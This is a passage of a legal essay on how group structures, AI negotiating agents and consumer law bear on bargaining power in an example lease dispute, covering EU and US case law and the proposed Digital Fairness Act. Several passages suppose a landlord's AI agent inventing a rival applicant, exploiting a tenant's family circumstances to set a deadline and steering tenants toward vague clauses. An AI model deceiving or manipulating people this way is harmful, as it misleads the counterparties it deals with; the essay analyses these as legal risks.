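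Akzo Nobel argued that the Commission needed more evidence than the shareholding, and that only influence over commercial policy in a narrow sense, such as prices and distribution, should matter. The court rejected both arguments. It held that all economic, organisational and legal links between the companies are relevant, and that they cannot all be listed because they vary from case to case.

The maximum fine also depended on which companies counted as one undertaking, because the law caps a fine at 10% of the undertaking's turnover. The whole group had a turnover of €13 billion in 2003. In the lower court, the companies argued unsuccessfully that the fine exceeded 10% of one subsidiary's turnover.

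The Commission defended the presumption partly by arguing that a company has all the information about how it works internally. The same argument applies to the lease, because a tenant can often find out from a public register who owns the letting company, but not who approved the exit fee. A court could therefore presume that a wholly owned landlord negotiates with its parent's support and leave it to the group to prove otherwise. This would go further than *Akzo Nobel*, which is about a parent's influence over its subsidiary, because a parent can direct a subsidiary closely and still refuse to give it any money.

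In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed a victim to claim against a subsidiary for its parent's infringement. Sumal, a Spanish company, had bought two trucks from a Spanish subsidiary of Daimler between 1997 and 1999. The European Commission later found that Daimler had made arrangements on truck prices with fourteen other European producers. Sumal sued the subsidiary for €22,204.35, although the Commission's decision did not name it. According to the press release on the Court's *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021), Sumal had to prove that economic, organisational and legal links united Daimler and the subsidiary, and that the subsidiary's business had a specific link to the infringement. In principle, Sumal could prove the second point by showing that the cartel concerned the same products the subsidiary sold.

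A subsidiary doesn't control its parent, so its liability has to rest on belonging to the same economic unit. The Court of Justice of the European Union calls the undertaking a "functional concept", meaning that its boundaries depend on the subject of the dispute. If the property group also ran hotels, a hotel subsidiary would probably not be liable for a cartel among landlords. This limit makes sense for liability but is less useful for measuring bargaining power, because hotel profits can help a landlord hold out with an empty flat.

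### Who is small enough to protect

Size tests are closer to the tenant's problem because they are used to decide which firms need help. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003) defines a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) as one with fewer than 250 staff and either an annual turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. The letting company has only 40 staff, but the definition also counts the staff and finances of related firms, to exclude "groups of enterprises whose economic power may exceed that of genuine SMEs".

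How much of another firm's figures a company must add to its own depends on the relationship between them. If no other firm holds 25% or more of the company, it is normally autonomous and counts only its own figures. A firm that holds at least 25% but has no majority or other form of control is a partner, and the company adds a share of the partner's figures equal to the percentage held. A firm with a majority of the votes is a linked enterprise, and the company adds all of that firm's figures.

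Suppose the property group's 600 staff do not include the letting company's 40.

| The group's stake in the letting company | Group staff added | Total | Under 250? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0 | 40 | Yes |
| 25% | 150 | 190 | Yes |
| 30% | 180 | 220 | Yes |
| 35% | 210 | 250 | No |
| 50% | 300 | 340 | No |
| 100% | 600 | 640 | No |

In the lease example, the group owns the letting company outright, so the total is 640 and the company is not an SME. If the group owned only 30%, the company would be an SME.

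The definition also links two firms if one can appoint most of the other's board, or has a right under a contract or the other's articles to exercise a dominant influence over it. All 600 staff would then count even if the group held only 34% of its letting company, or none of it. This partly prevents a group from keeping its letting company small by limiting its stake. The European Commission's *User Guide to the SME Definition* tells firms to consider both legal and actual control.

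Companies can also be linked through a person who controls them. If one person held a majority in ten letting companies, the ten would count together because they operate in the same market. Unlike in the taxi case, nobody would have to show how the owner handled the companies' money.

Some of the rules are based more on policy than on power. Venture capital firms, universities and some other investors can hold up to 50% of a company without the two counting as partners, because the Commission wants to encourage investment in small firms. A company in which public bodies control 25% or more usually can't be an SME. A company that outgrows the limits keeps its SME status until it has exceeded them for two years running, but according to the guide, a takeover can end that status immediately.

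The recommendation is not binding by itself, but EU legislation has adopted its definition for several purposes. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 651/2014*, which exempts certain kinds of state aid, copies the definition into an annex. Recital 5 of the *EU Cyber Resilience Act* states that the rules on partner and linked enterprises should apply in full.

The Small Business Administration, the American agency that decides which firms count as small for purposes such as federal contracts, treats two firms as affiliates if one has the power to control the other or a third party can control both, whether or not anyone uses that power. It then adds all of an affiliate's staff or revenue to the firm's own. The agency measures many industries by revenue, but this example uses headcount to make comparison with the EU easier. If the property group held 30% of the letting company and one other investor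 held the remaining 70%, the count would normally stay at 40. If hundreds of small investors shared the 70%, the group's block would probably give it control, and the count would be 640. The agency would not count 220 in either case, because it never adds only a proportional share of another firm's staff. A minority owner can also have control if it can block important decisions.

The American method requires a judgment about power, which is harder to make than a percentage calculation but also harder to manipulate. The EU's proportional method is predictable, but an owner with 30% of a company's shares doesn't necessarily supply 30% of the company's strength.

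### Affiliates in frontier AI laws

American states have recently counted affiliates when deciding which AI developers are large. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares its controller, directly or through intermediaries. Most of the law's obligations apply only to large developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out.

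New York's RAISE Act originally covered companies that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) uses California's revenue test instead and takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

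Illinois has followed with SB 315, the bill for its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which defines affiliates in the same words. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the thresholds in the enacted law as "materially identical" to those in California and New York. Large developers in Illinois will have to publish a safety framework from January 1, 2028 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

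This change moved New York's test from what a developer does to how much revenue its group has. The original law could have covered a start-up that spent $150 million on computing but had little revenue and no rich affiliates. That start-up would not be a large frontier developer now. If a technology company with billions in revenue bought a majority of it, the start-up would become one no later than the following year.

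A minority investor is a harder case. Suppose a developer has $100 million in revenue, and a company with $200 billion in revenue owns 30% of it. None of the three states adds a proportion of the investor's revenue, so the developer is not large unless the investor controls it. The EU's method for SMEs would add $60 billion. The states' definitions don't explain what counts as control, so it could be disputed whether an investor with great influence but no majority has it. New York requires privately held large developers to disclose everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, which will identify some of these investors.

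These laws do not directly affect the tenant's lease, because they are about catastrophic risks and neither the letting company nor the property group trains frontier models. But the laws do show that lawmakers can count a group's revenue when deciding what duties one of its companies has, without making the rest of the group pay that company's debts.

### Who controls the terms

American labour law has a joint-employer test that applies directly to bargaining. An employer must negotiate with a union that represents its employees, but some workers get their pay from one company and much of their direction from another. If the two companies are joint employers, both must negotiate with the union.

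The best-known dispute began at a recycling plant in Milpitas, California, run by the waste company Browning-Ferris. Leadpoint, a staffing firm, hired and paid most of the people who sorted the waste. Browning-Ferris controlled the speed of the sorting lines and could reject workers. Its contract also barred Leadpoint from paying them more than Browning-Ferris paid its own staff for similar work.

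In 2015 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections, held by three votes to two that Browning-Ferris was a joint employer. The majority thought the right to control working conditions was enough, even if a company never used it or used it only through the staffing firm, Leadpoint in this case. A union that could negotiate only with Leadpoint would have had little hope of a raise above the cap. The board added that a joint employer has to bargain only over the terms it has authority to control.

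A federal appeals court partly agreed in 2018. It accepted that unused and indirect control can matter, but criticised the board for not distinguishing control over the workers' terms from the ordinary oversight any customer has over a contractor. The board adopted a narrower rule in 2020 and a broader replacement in 2023, but a federal court in Texas struck down the 2023 rule in March 2024, before it took effect.

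The 2020 rule is therefore the standard in force. A company is a joint employer only if it actually exercises substantial direct and immediate control over essential terms such as wages, hours, hiring or dismissal. Unused or indirect control can support other evidence but isn't enough by itself. A cap on the wages a client will reimburse does not count as direct control over pay.

Tenants have no similar right to make a landlord's parent company negotiate, but a judge could use the same method to decide whose strength affected a lease. As under *Bestfoods*, the property group's strength would count if its pricing team set the AI agent's minimum rent. If the group has a right to veto discounts but has never used it, the answer depends on whether the judge prefers the 2015 or the 2020 approach.

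The 2015 approach seems better suited to bargaining power. A letting company that knows its parent would refuse a discount may not offer one, so the tenant faces a firmer landlord even though the parent never vetoes anything. The narrower rule helps employers, who want to know in advance whether they have a duty to bargain, but that matters less to a judge reviewing a finished deal.

The idea of limiting the duty to the terms a company controls is also useful. If the group set the rent and the letting company wrote the repair clause itself, a judge could count the group's strength when considering the rent but not the repair clause. The tenant would then have to prove who decided each disputed term, which the agent's settings and logs might make easier than it was with human negotiators.

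### Degrees of influence

Under UK merger control, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one business any of three levels of control over another. The lowest is material influence, which lets an investor affect a company's policy but not dictate it. An investor with de facto control can dictate policy in practice, and one with a controlling interest normally has a majority of the votes. A stake with more than 25% of the votes usually brings material influence because it can block certain shareholder resolutions, but a smaller stake can also be enough, especially if the investor has other ties to the company.

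The CMA applied this scale to Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, supplied most of its computing power and had rights to use its technology. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered him a job, and within days he was back at OpenAI. In December, the CMA invited comments on whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI.

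The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. The CMA believed that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and still had a high level of it, but had not gained de facto control. It took into account that OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for computing. The decision concerned only the CMA's power to investigate, and the CMA made clear that it had not found the partnership free of competition concerns.

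The case shows that a company can have power in another company's affairs without a majority of its shares or votes. Microsoft's influence came largely from money, computing and contracts. On the CMA's scale, a property group with 30% of the votes in the letting company would probably have material influence. A judge could then give the group's strength some weight without treating the two companies as one. But the scale measures how much say an investor has, not how much help it gives.

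### A developer that only licenses a model

In the lease example, the developer holds no shares in the letting company or the property group, so tests based on ownership do not count it as one party with them. Under the EU's definition of an SME, the letting company would not add the developer's staff to its own headcount. The state AI laws also rely on control, and paying for a model doesn't make a customer the developer's affiliate.

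Some of the tests can link companies for reasons other than ownership. The nearest comparison is a franchise, in which a business trades under another company's brand and follows its rules. The European Commission does not automatically treat the two as linked, but it does if the franchise agreement gives one a dominant influence over the other. The American small-business rules are more lenient and generally disregard the restrictions in a franchise or licence agreement, provided the smaller firm can keep its profits and bears the risk of loss. A letting company that pays for a model and loses money when a flat stands empty would easily meet those conditions.

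EU competition law can also count two companies as one party when neither owns the other. *Akzo Nobel* relied on a 2006 judgment about Spanish petrol stations. In that judgment, the court explained that an operator who sells fuel for a supplier may belong to the supplier's economic unit if the operator bears none of the commercial risk. The letting company bears the risk of unpaid rent itself, so it wouldn't belong to the developer's economic unit.

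Dependence could be a better argument. The CMA's idea of material influence might apply if the letting company could not operate without one developer's model and the developer used this to dictate the rents it charged. An ordinary licence is unlikely to create this relationship. The developer may forbid certain uses and can usually cut off access, but it has no particular interest in whether this tenant pays 1,150 or 1,240, and the letting company can probably switch to another model.

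A test based on control over the terms comes closest. Like the *Bestfoods* test, it would probably cover a developer that chooses each tenant's offer, but not one that only supplies a general model. It is arguable whether it would cover a developer that sells a finished leasing agent that refuses by default to waive exit fees. The letting company could have changed the default, but many customers never do.

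Even if the developer chose every offer, a judge would have little reason to count all its money as part of the letting company's bargaining position. That money doesn't help the letting company survive a month without rent unless the developer has agreed to cover the loss. And if every customer were treated as being as large as its supplier, a landlord with one flat would count as a large company just by paying a monthly subscription. The landlord gets the use of the model's skill, and a court can count that as the landlord's own without treating the two companies as one.

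### The case against counting a group as one

Company law keeps the assets of different companies apart for good reasons. The legal scholar Ernst Freund argued in *The Legal Nature of Corporations* (1897) that the corporate form protects property both from insiders who might abandon the venture and from outsiders, according to *Ernst Freund as Precursor of the Rational Study of Corporate Law*. Keeping assets apart also saves lenders work. A bank that lends to the letting company can study one set of accounts, but if the group's other debts could fall on the letting company, the bank would have to study the whole group and would probably charge more.

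American lawyers have made a similar complaint about EU competition law. Constantine Cannon's *A Warning For Corporate Parents In The EU's Akzo Nobel Case* calls the ruling "directly contrary" to the American principle that a corporation can limit its liability by setting up subsidiaries. Since *Copperweld*, a 1984 U.S. Supreme Court case, American antitrust law has also treated a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as one party when deciding whether they conspired. But that rule protects the group, because a single party cannot conspire with itself, whereas *Akzo Nobel* allows the Commission to fine the parent as well as the subsidiary.

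*Sumal* is more worrying for lenders because a subsidiary may have to pay for what its parent did. A 2022 commentary on the case, *The Theory of Economic Unit and the ‘Downward’ Liability of Subsidiaries*, also has the words "Better Not!" in its title. But the ruling helps victims. *Court of Justice Sumal Judgment Civil Liability of Subsidiary* notes that they can sue more companies, in more courts, and can rely on the Commission's decision against the parent.

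The objection is weaker when combining the companies doesn't make one pay another's debts. For example, a subsidiary that loses its SME status may lose a subsidy, and a large AI developer has to publish more documents. Counting the property group's strength when judging the exit fee is closer to these examples than to *Sumal*.

A group also might not act as one. Managers of sister companies sometimes compete for money from the parent, and a parent may let a subsidiary fail. Adding members to a side can even weaken it (the joint-bargaining paradox). In *American Needle* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat the teams of the National Football League as a single business when they licensed their logos together, because each team had its own interests in that market. A presumption that the parent can rebut deals with this problem in principle, but companies have rarely managed to rebut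 the one in *Akzo Nobel*, and critics regard it as almost automatic. A court that borrowed it for bargaining power would have to take contrary evidence more seriously, such as proof that the letting company set its own rents and had never received money from the group.

Counting control as a reason to treat companies as one party may also discourage useful supervision. Suppose the property group reviews the AI agent's conversations to check that it doesn't invent rival applicants. If a court treated this as proof that the group controlled the negotiation, the group might stop checking. The appeals court in the *Browning-Ferris* litigation wanted the board to separate control over workers' terms from routine oversight. The same distinction would help here, because a court could count the group's decision to set a minimum rent as control without counting its checks for lies.

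Enterprise analysis can also work against the side that looks weaker. If the tenant were a bakery with eight staff, and a food company with 300 staff owned 60% of it, the bakery would have 308 staff under the EU's definition and would no longer be an SME. That may be right if the food company's lawyers negotiated the lease. But if the food company was in financial trouble and left the bakery to manage alone, the staff count would make the bakery look stronger than it was when it signed.

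## Do the rules that protect weaker parties look at the agent, the company or both?

A tenant who wants to escape an exit fee or a roof bill needs a rule of contract law, because lawmakers designed the tests for grouping companies for other purposes. When deciding whether a contract is unconscionable, a judge considers how much real choice the weaker side had. EU consumer law depends on which category each side belongs to, and *contra proferentem* depends on who supplied an unclear clause.

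### A lack of meaningful choice

A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided the leading American case on unconscionability, *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.*, in 1965. Ora Lee Williams had been buying household goods on credit from the same shop since 1957. Under her contracts, the shop spread each payment across everything she had ever bought there, so she did not own any item until she had paid for them all. In 1962 she bought a stereo for $514.95 and fell behind on her payments, and the shop tried to take everything back. The shop knew she was raising seven children on $218 a month from the government, because the back of the stereo contract listed that sum and her social worker's name.

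Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, described unconscionability as "an absence of meaningful choice" for one side, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. Lawyers now call these the procedural and substantive elements. Wright wrote that a gross inequality of bargaining power often takes away meaningful choice, and that fine print and deceptive selling can also do so if they keep a buyer with little education from understanding the terms. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Williams's contracts were unconscionable.

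Most American courts want some evidence of both elements, though many accept less of one if there is a lot of the other. One side's greater strength is not enough on its own, and the official comment on the American statute for sales of goods explains that the doctrine exists to prevent oppression and unfair surprise, not to reallocate risks just because one side was stronger.

Wright concentrated on Williams's situation and what the furniture shop knew about it. He did not try to work out how big or rich the shop was.

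### Uber v Heller

The Supreme Court of Canada applied a two-part test of its own in *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020). David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app and earned C$400 to C$600 a week. When he sued in Ontario, claiming that drivers were employees, Uber relied on a clause in its standard contract requiring mediation and then arbitration in Amsterdam. Starting that process would have cost him US$14,500 in fees, close to his annual income, and the contract did not mention these fees.

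The majority held the clause invalid because the parties had unequal bargaining power and the result was an improvident bargain. Bargaining power is unequal when one side cannot adequately protect its own interests while making the contract. Two common examples are when a person depends on the other side so heavily that refusing the deal would have serious consequences, and when only one side can fully understand the terms. A bargain is improvident if, at the time of the contract, it unduly benefits the stronger side or unduly harms the weaker one.

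The majority also decided that the weaker side doesn't have to prove that the stronger side knew about the weakness. In Australia, the weakness must have been sufficiently evident to the stronger side. An Australian judge would therefore have to decide whether the letting company knew what its AI agent had learned about the child's exams, but a Canadian judge wouldn't have to.

*Heller* also bears on whose strength counts. Heller's contract was with a Dutch company in the Uber group, but the majority compared his sophistication with that of "a large multinational corporation", without piercing the corporate veil or applying any test for grouping companies. The judges did not explain why the whole group's sophistication counted, so the case is weak authority for counting it in every dispute. But they evidently did not think the group could make itself look smaller by contracting through a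 subsidiary.

### What an AI negotiator changes

Courts look at many facts to decide whether somebody had a real choice. An AI agent on the company's side changes some of those facts but not others.

| Fact | Effect of the company's AI agent |
|---|---|
| The weaker side's education and language skills | No direct effect, but the agent can explain or translate a clause, or make it more confusing |
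| Independent advice | The weaker side may mistake the agent's explanations for advice |
| Other offers on the market | Usually none |
| Time to decide | The agent can set a different deadline for each person |
| Hidden or unclear terms | The agent can answer questions, but it can also produce long terms that nobody else has seen |
| Deception | The agent may invent facts, such as a rival applicant |
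| What the stronger side knew | The agent's conversations leave a record |

The tenant's alternatives are probably the most important of these facts, and they depend mainly on the housing market. Software can affect them if many landlords use the same product. In 2024 the U.S. Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, alleging that landlords gave it confidential data and used its recommendations to align their rents. If that happened in the lease example, the developer's position would matter even though it owns no flats, because the tenant could not avoid high rents by going to another landlord.

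An AI agent might change the weaker party's access to advice more than any other fact. The majority in *Heller* accepted that independent advice can make up for an inequality. The letting company's agent may explain the lease more patiently than any solicitor the tenant could afford, but it works for the landlord, and its Friday deadline leaves the tenant little time to ask anyone else. A judge should not treat a helpful conversation with the other side's agent as independent advice.

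The exit fee of four months' rent comes to 4,600 at 1,150 a month. If the tenant leaves halfway through a one-year lease and the flat stands empty for a month before the company re-lets it for 1,000, the company loses 1,150 for the empty month and 150 for each of the remaining five, or 1,900 in total. A fee more than twice that loss looks like a bad bargain, though the company might reply that some flats take much longer to fill.

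The tenant would have more trouble with the other element. They evidently understood the fee, since they objected to it, so their best argument is that they depended on the landlord. Moving costs worth 100 a month are unlikely to persuade a judge of that. If no other flat near the school was available and the agent used the exams to set the deadline, the tenant would have a much stronger case.

The agent's skill and the property group's resources both count here, but only as far as they reduced the tenant's choice. Staff numbers alone, 40 at the letting company and 600 more in the rest of the group, would not decide the claim for either side.

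### Can a judge measure bargaining power?

The American law professor Daniel Barnhizer argued in *Inequality of Bargaining Power* (2005) that courts have no coherent way of measuring bargaining power. They tend to infer it from rough signs such as wealth, size or education, without establishing whether these made a difference in the particular negotiation. For example, a rich landlord may have less power than a poor tenant if the landlord is desperate to fill the building before selling it, or if the tenant has three other offers.

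An AI agent makes the usual signs of bargaining strength even less reliable. Staff numbers are a poor guide to the strength of a company whose software can bargain with hundreds of tenants at once. Economists can calculate each side's share of the surplus if they know the worst terms each would accept. Researchers who did this with AI negotiators had set those terms themselves, but a judge rarely knows them.

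The agent's records could help explain why the tenant was left with the exit fee. If the agent had renewed 2,000 leases and never removed the fee, the tenant almost certainly had no chance of removing it, whatever mix of software, money and company policy was responsible. If the agent had removed the fee for everyone who mentioned another flat, the tenant lacked alternatives or information.

*Heller* offers another test, which is whether the weaker side could protect itself, not how the two sides' total power compares. That is easier to decide but still vague. Justice Brown, who agreed with the result for a different reason, complained that the majority's test would make contracts less certain.

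Rules that protect people by status mostly avoid this problem, but they cover some people who don't need protection and miss others who do.

### Protection by status in EU law

The EU's Directive 93/13 on unfair terms protects people who deal with a business for purposes outside their own trade, business or profession, regardless of the size of either side. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Asbeek Brusse and de Man Garabito* (2013) that the directive covers a lease of a home by a professional landlord to a private tenant. It also held that a judge who finds a penalty clause unfair must set the clause aside and may not reduce the penalty to a reasonable amount instead.

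The clearest example of protection by status is *Costea* (2015). Horațiu Costea, a Romanian commercial lawyer, borrowed money from a bank and later challenged one of its charges. His law firm's property secured the loan, and he had signed for the firm as well as for himself. The Court of Justice held that he could still be a consumer if the loan had nothing to do with his profession, regardless of what he actually knew about such contracts. The judges reasoned that even a lawyer may be in a weak position against a bank that has written the terms in advance.

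The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 defines a trader as someone who acts for business purposes, including through another person acting in their name or on their behalf. The directive does not cover residential leases, but its definition expresses the general idea that a company remains the trader when an employee or an outside firm speaks for it. An AI agent is not a "person", but its acts count as the company's, so the company is still the trader when it uses one.

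The outside firm can have duties too. In *Tiketa* (2022), a case about a ticket for a cancelled event, the Court of Justice held that the organiser and the website that sold the ticket on its behalf could both be traders. A developer that ran the whole renewal service in the letting company's name might also be a second trader, at least under a statute with a similar definition. The AI agent itself cannot be one because it has no legal personality.

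In *Wathelet* (2016), Sabrina Wathelet had bought a used car for €4,000 from a Belgian garage. When it broke down a few months later, the garage charged her about €2,000 for the repair. She refused to pay, and the garage then told her it had sold the car for a private owner. EU law at the time gave buyers a guarantee against professional sellers but not against private ones. The Court of Justice held that the garage could count as the seller if it had not properly told her that the owner was a private individual. The national court had to consider how far the garage had been involved in the sale and how it had presented the car.

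Suppose the flat belonged to a retired teacher and the letting company's AI agent had never mentioned this. *Wathelet* is about goods, but the same reasoning would support treating the company as the landlord, because the tenant thought they were dealing with a business. The agent's messages would be the main evidence. The position is less clear if the agent presented itself as speaking for the property group. *Wathelet* might help the tenant argue that the group was the supplier, but the group would have to have taken part in the letting, not just allowed its name to be used.

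### Terms that an AI has negotiated

Under Directive 93/13, a term is unfair if it goes against good faith and causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. This test covers only terms that were not individually negotiated. A term is not individually negotiated if the business drafted it in advance and the consumer could not influence it. A business that claims it individually negotiated a standard term has to prove it.

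Lawmakers wrote this exception when individual negotiation with consumers was expensive and therefore rare. An AI agent can discuss every clause with every tenant at almost no cost, so a company could claim that its whole lease was negotiated and falls outside the test. In the lease example, that claim should fail for the exit fee, because the tenant objected to the fee and the agent left it in, which suggests that the tenant had no influence over it. The company could point to the rent discount, but a concession on one term does not show that the consumer could have changed another.

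The case would be harder if the agent had offered to reduce the fee to three months' rent in return for a higher monthly payment. The tenant would then have had some influence, within limits the company had programmed. A judge who counted this as individual negotiation would let the company escape the fairness test by using a better negotiator. Some countries avoid this problem by going further than the directive requires. French law, for example, applies its fairness test even to terms a consumer has negotiated.

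Lombardi (2026), in *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts*, warns that companies can use AI to write tailored but inscrutable terms for each customer, widening an existing gap in bargaining power. Lombardi argues that changing terms on the basis of undisclosed factors breaches the duty to write them in plain and intelligible language. That goes too far as a general rule, because the duty concerns whether a consumer can understand the term and its consequences. A tenant can understand a fee of four months' rent without knowing why the software set it at four. Personalisation does, however, make it easier to show that the consumer had no influence, since a tenant does not shape a term that software adjusts to their profile.

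Lombardi also doubts that people truly consent to such contracts, citing a 2023 survey in which fewer than 43% of respondents in several EU countries felt fully in control of the content they saw and the decisions they made online. This evidence is indirect, because the survey did not test whether people understood AI-written clauses.

The law firm Freshfields is more confident about the existing law and considers the EU's main consumer directives fairly ready for automated contracting because they are technology-neutral. This seems mostly right for the lease, because the tenant is a consumer and the letting company is a business whether a clerk or an AI agent sends the terms.

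A status rule can also take some account of a person's situation. In *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026) advised the EU to keep the "average consumer" as the standard by which judges assess business practices, but to recognise "digital vulnerability", which can arise from the way a system works or the moment at which it reaches someone. Apple, Temu and TikTok were among the companies that supported the project, though according to the report they are not responsible for its contents. On this view, a well-educated tenant could be vulnerable when facing an agent that knows about their family and has set a Friday deadline.

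### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November 2026. The act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which bans misleading and aggressive selling, with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would leave Directive 93/13 in place, because a Commission review had found that directive still relevant and necessary. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a text and have no timetable, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

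Article 26, on AI agents, applies to businesses that offer consumers software that can conclude contracts for them, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some of them (based on criteria such as a maximum price) or none. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest, it would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen to confirm none. The Czech site CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that the legal scholar Christoph Busch describes the disclosure duty as a way to keep AI agents from becoming "double agents".

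The proposal treats a consumer's agent as acting for the consumer. William Fry compares this with a recent American ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent. An appeals court cancelled the preliminary order Amazon had won against the agent because, on the evidence so far, the user directing the agent was the one accessing Amazon's systems.

Article 26 would probably not cover the letting company's agent, which concludes contracts for the landlord. Jones Day summarises the article more broadly, as a rule for businesses that use AI agents to conclude contracts. Even on that reading, the tenant would gain little because they already confirm the lease by signing it.

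Other parts of the proposal would be more useful to the tenant. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and an annex lists ten practices that are always unfair. One is creating false scarcity through a misleading claim about availability, which could well cover an agent inventing a rival applicant for the flat. Article 34 would let courts order a business to disclose evidence about how an online practice works, while protecting trade secrets.

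The proposal would also reword the definition of vulnerability. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new definition would cover disability, age, credulity and any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A tenant who thinks clearly but has nowhere else to go might not qualify. The definition would affect who is protected by Article 13, which would ban personalised prices that are based on profiling and reasonably likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers. The ban would apply only if the business knew with reasonable certainty that the consumer belonged to one of these groups, so a court might again have to decide whether the company knew what its agent had learned.

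According to CIOtrends, the act would apply to businesses of every size, and size would affect only penalties. The letting company would therefore have the same duties as the property group. If it became liable for an unfair online practice, Article 36 would let it recover money from business partners that had contributed. William Fry points out that the recitals expressly mention third-party software. The tenant would deal only with the letting company, which would settle shares with the software's developer afterwards.

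None of this would decide whether the exit fee is valid, because Article 2 leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, written on the day of the proposal, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) left open whether the Act would protect consumers well in relation to AI agents and personalised prices.

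### Who supplied an unclear clause?

To apply *contra proferentem*, a judge has to know who supplied the words. Under the American Law Institute's summary of contract law, the judge favours the meaning that works against the party who supplied the words or "from whom a writing otherwise proceeds". If an employee or a lawyer wrote a clause for the letting company, the company supplied it.

Courts normally interpret unclear wording in an insurance policy against the insurer. But an insurance broker usually acts for the customer, so if the broker writes a special clause and the insurer accepts it, the customer may count as the party that supplied it.

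Courts can't read an unclear clause against its drafter if both sides drafted it together. Business contracts often include a statement that they did, whether or not it is true. American courts disagree about whether the rule should protect large insurance customers. In *Eagle Leasing* (1976), a federal appeals court saw no reason to favour a corporation of "immense size" whose lawyers were as good as the insurer's. In *AIU Insurance* (1990), the Supreme Court of California thought a large customer might lose the rule's protection if it had actually negotiated and jointly drafted the policy, but not merely because it was large.

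The English Court of Appeal held in *Persimmon Homes v Ove Arup* (2017) that the rule has a very limited role in commercial contracts between parties of equal bargaining power. Bargaining power can therefore matter even under a rule about drafting. If the bakery were the tenant and a large food company owned most of it, the landlord might argue that the bakery was sophisticated enough to look after itself. A judge following *AIU* would ask whether the food company's lawyers had worked on the lease.

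The *Draft Common Frame of Reference* (2009), a set of model rules for private law by a group of European academics, proposed a more direct link. Under its rules, a judge would read an unclear negotiated term against a party that had a dominant influence on it. A company whose AI agent wrote most of the text during the talks might count as such a party, even if the other side had suggested a few changes.

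### When an AI writes the clause

Suppose the AI agent wrote the clause on "necessary works" during its conversation with the tenant, and no human at the letting company read it. The company offered the clause, the developer built the model that produced it, and the tenant's question may have prompted its wording.

The letting company is the best candidate. The clause reached the tenant as part of the company's offer, and the company could have avoided the ambiguity by giving the agent an approved text or having someone check what the agent wrote. Landlords have long used printed leases bought from a publisher, and a landlord who does so supplies the terms to the tenant even without having read them. German law explicitly treats standard terms in consumer contracts as supplied by the business unless the consumer introduced them.

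The developer, like the publisher, is not a party to the lease, so reading the clause against it would have no effect. If the model keeps producing unclear repair clauses, the letting company may have a separate complaint against the developer under its licence. There is a case for looking beyond the landlord only when a form comes from a body that represents both sides, as some standard construction contracts do. A model that a company configures and instructs is not neutral in this sense.

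It is harder to decide who supplied a term when the tenant prompted the agent to write it. If the tenant asks for permission to have guests and the agent writes that guests may stay "for a reasonable period", a judge should read the phrase against the company, because its agent chose the words even though the tenant raised the subject. If the tenant pastes in their own sentence and the agent accepts it, the tenant supplied it. The same would normally be true of a sentence written by the tenant's own AI. Even after ten rounds of changes, a judge could use the record to see who introduced each phrase.

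A company could try to exploit this by having its agent ask tenants how they would like to phrase a clause, steer them towards a vague answer and then record the text as jointly drafted. A court could prevent this by treating a clause as jointly drafted only if the other side had a real chance to change the wording.

For a private tenant in the EU, it should rarely matter who wrote the clause, because Directive 93/13 favours the consumer's reading regardless of who chose the words. If "necessary works" is ambiguous, the tenant should not have to pay for the new roof. The bakery would have to rely on the ordinary rule and show that the clause came from the landlord's side.

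The conversation with the agent may settle the meaning of the disputed phrase before either rule applies. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court treated *contra proferentem* as a last resort for when a judge cannot work out what the parties meant. If the agent had told the bakery that "necessary works" covered only routine repairs, a judge who could consider that message would have good evidence of what both sides understood. If the agent had plainly said that the phrase included the roof, the bakery would probably have to pay.

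## Is a person with their own AI agent still the weaker party?

In the lease example, the tenant faces the landlord's AI agent alone. A tenant with their own agent could have it read the draft lease, look for other flats and answer the letting company's messages. The letting company might then argue that the two sides were evenly matched, so no judge should excuse the tenant from the exit fee. Whether that argument works depends on what the agent adds to the tenant's bargaining position and on who else influences the agent.

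### What a personal agent can add

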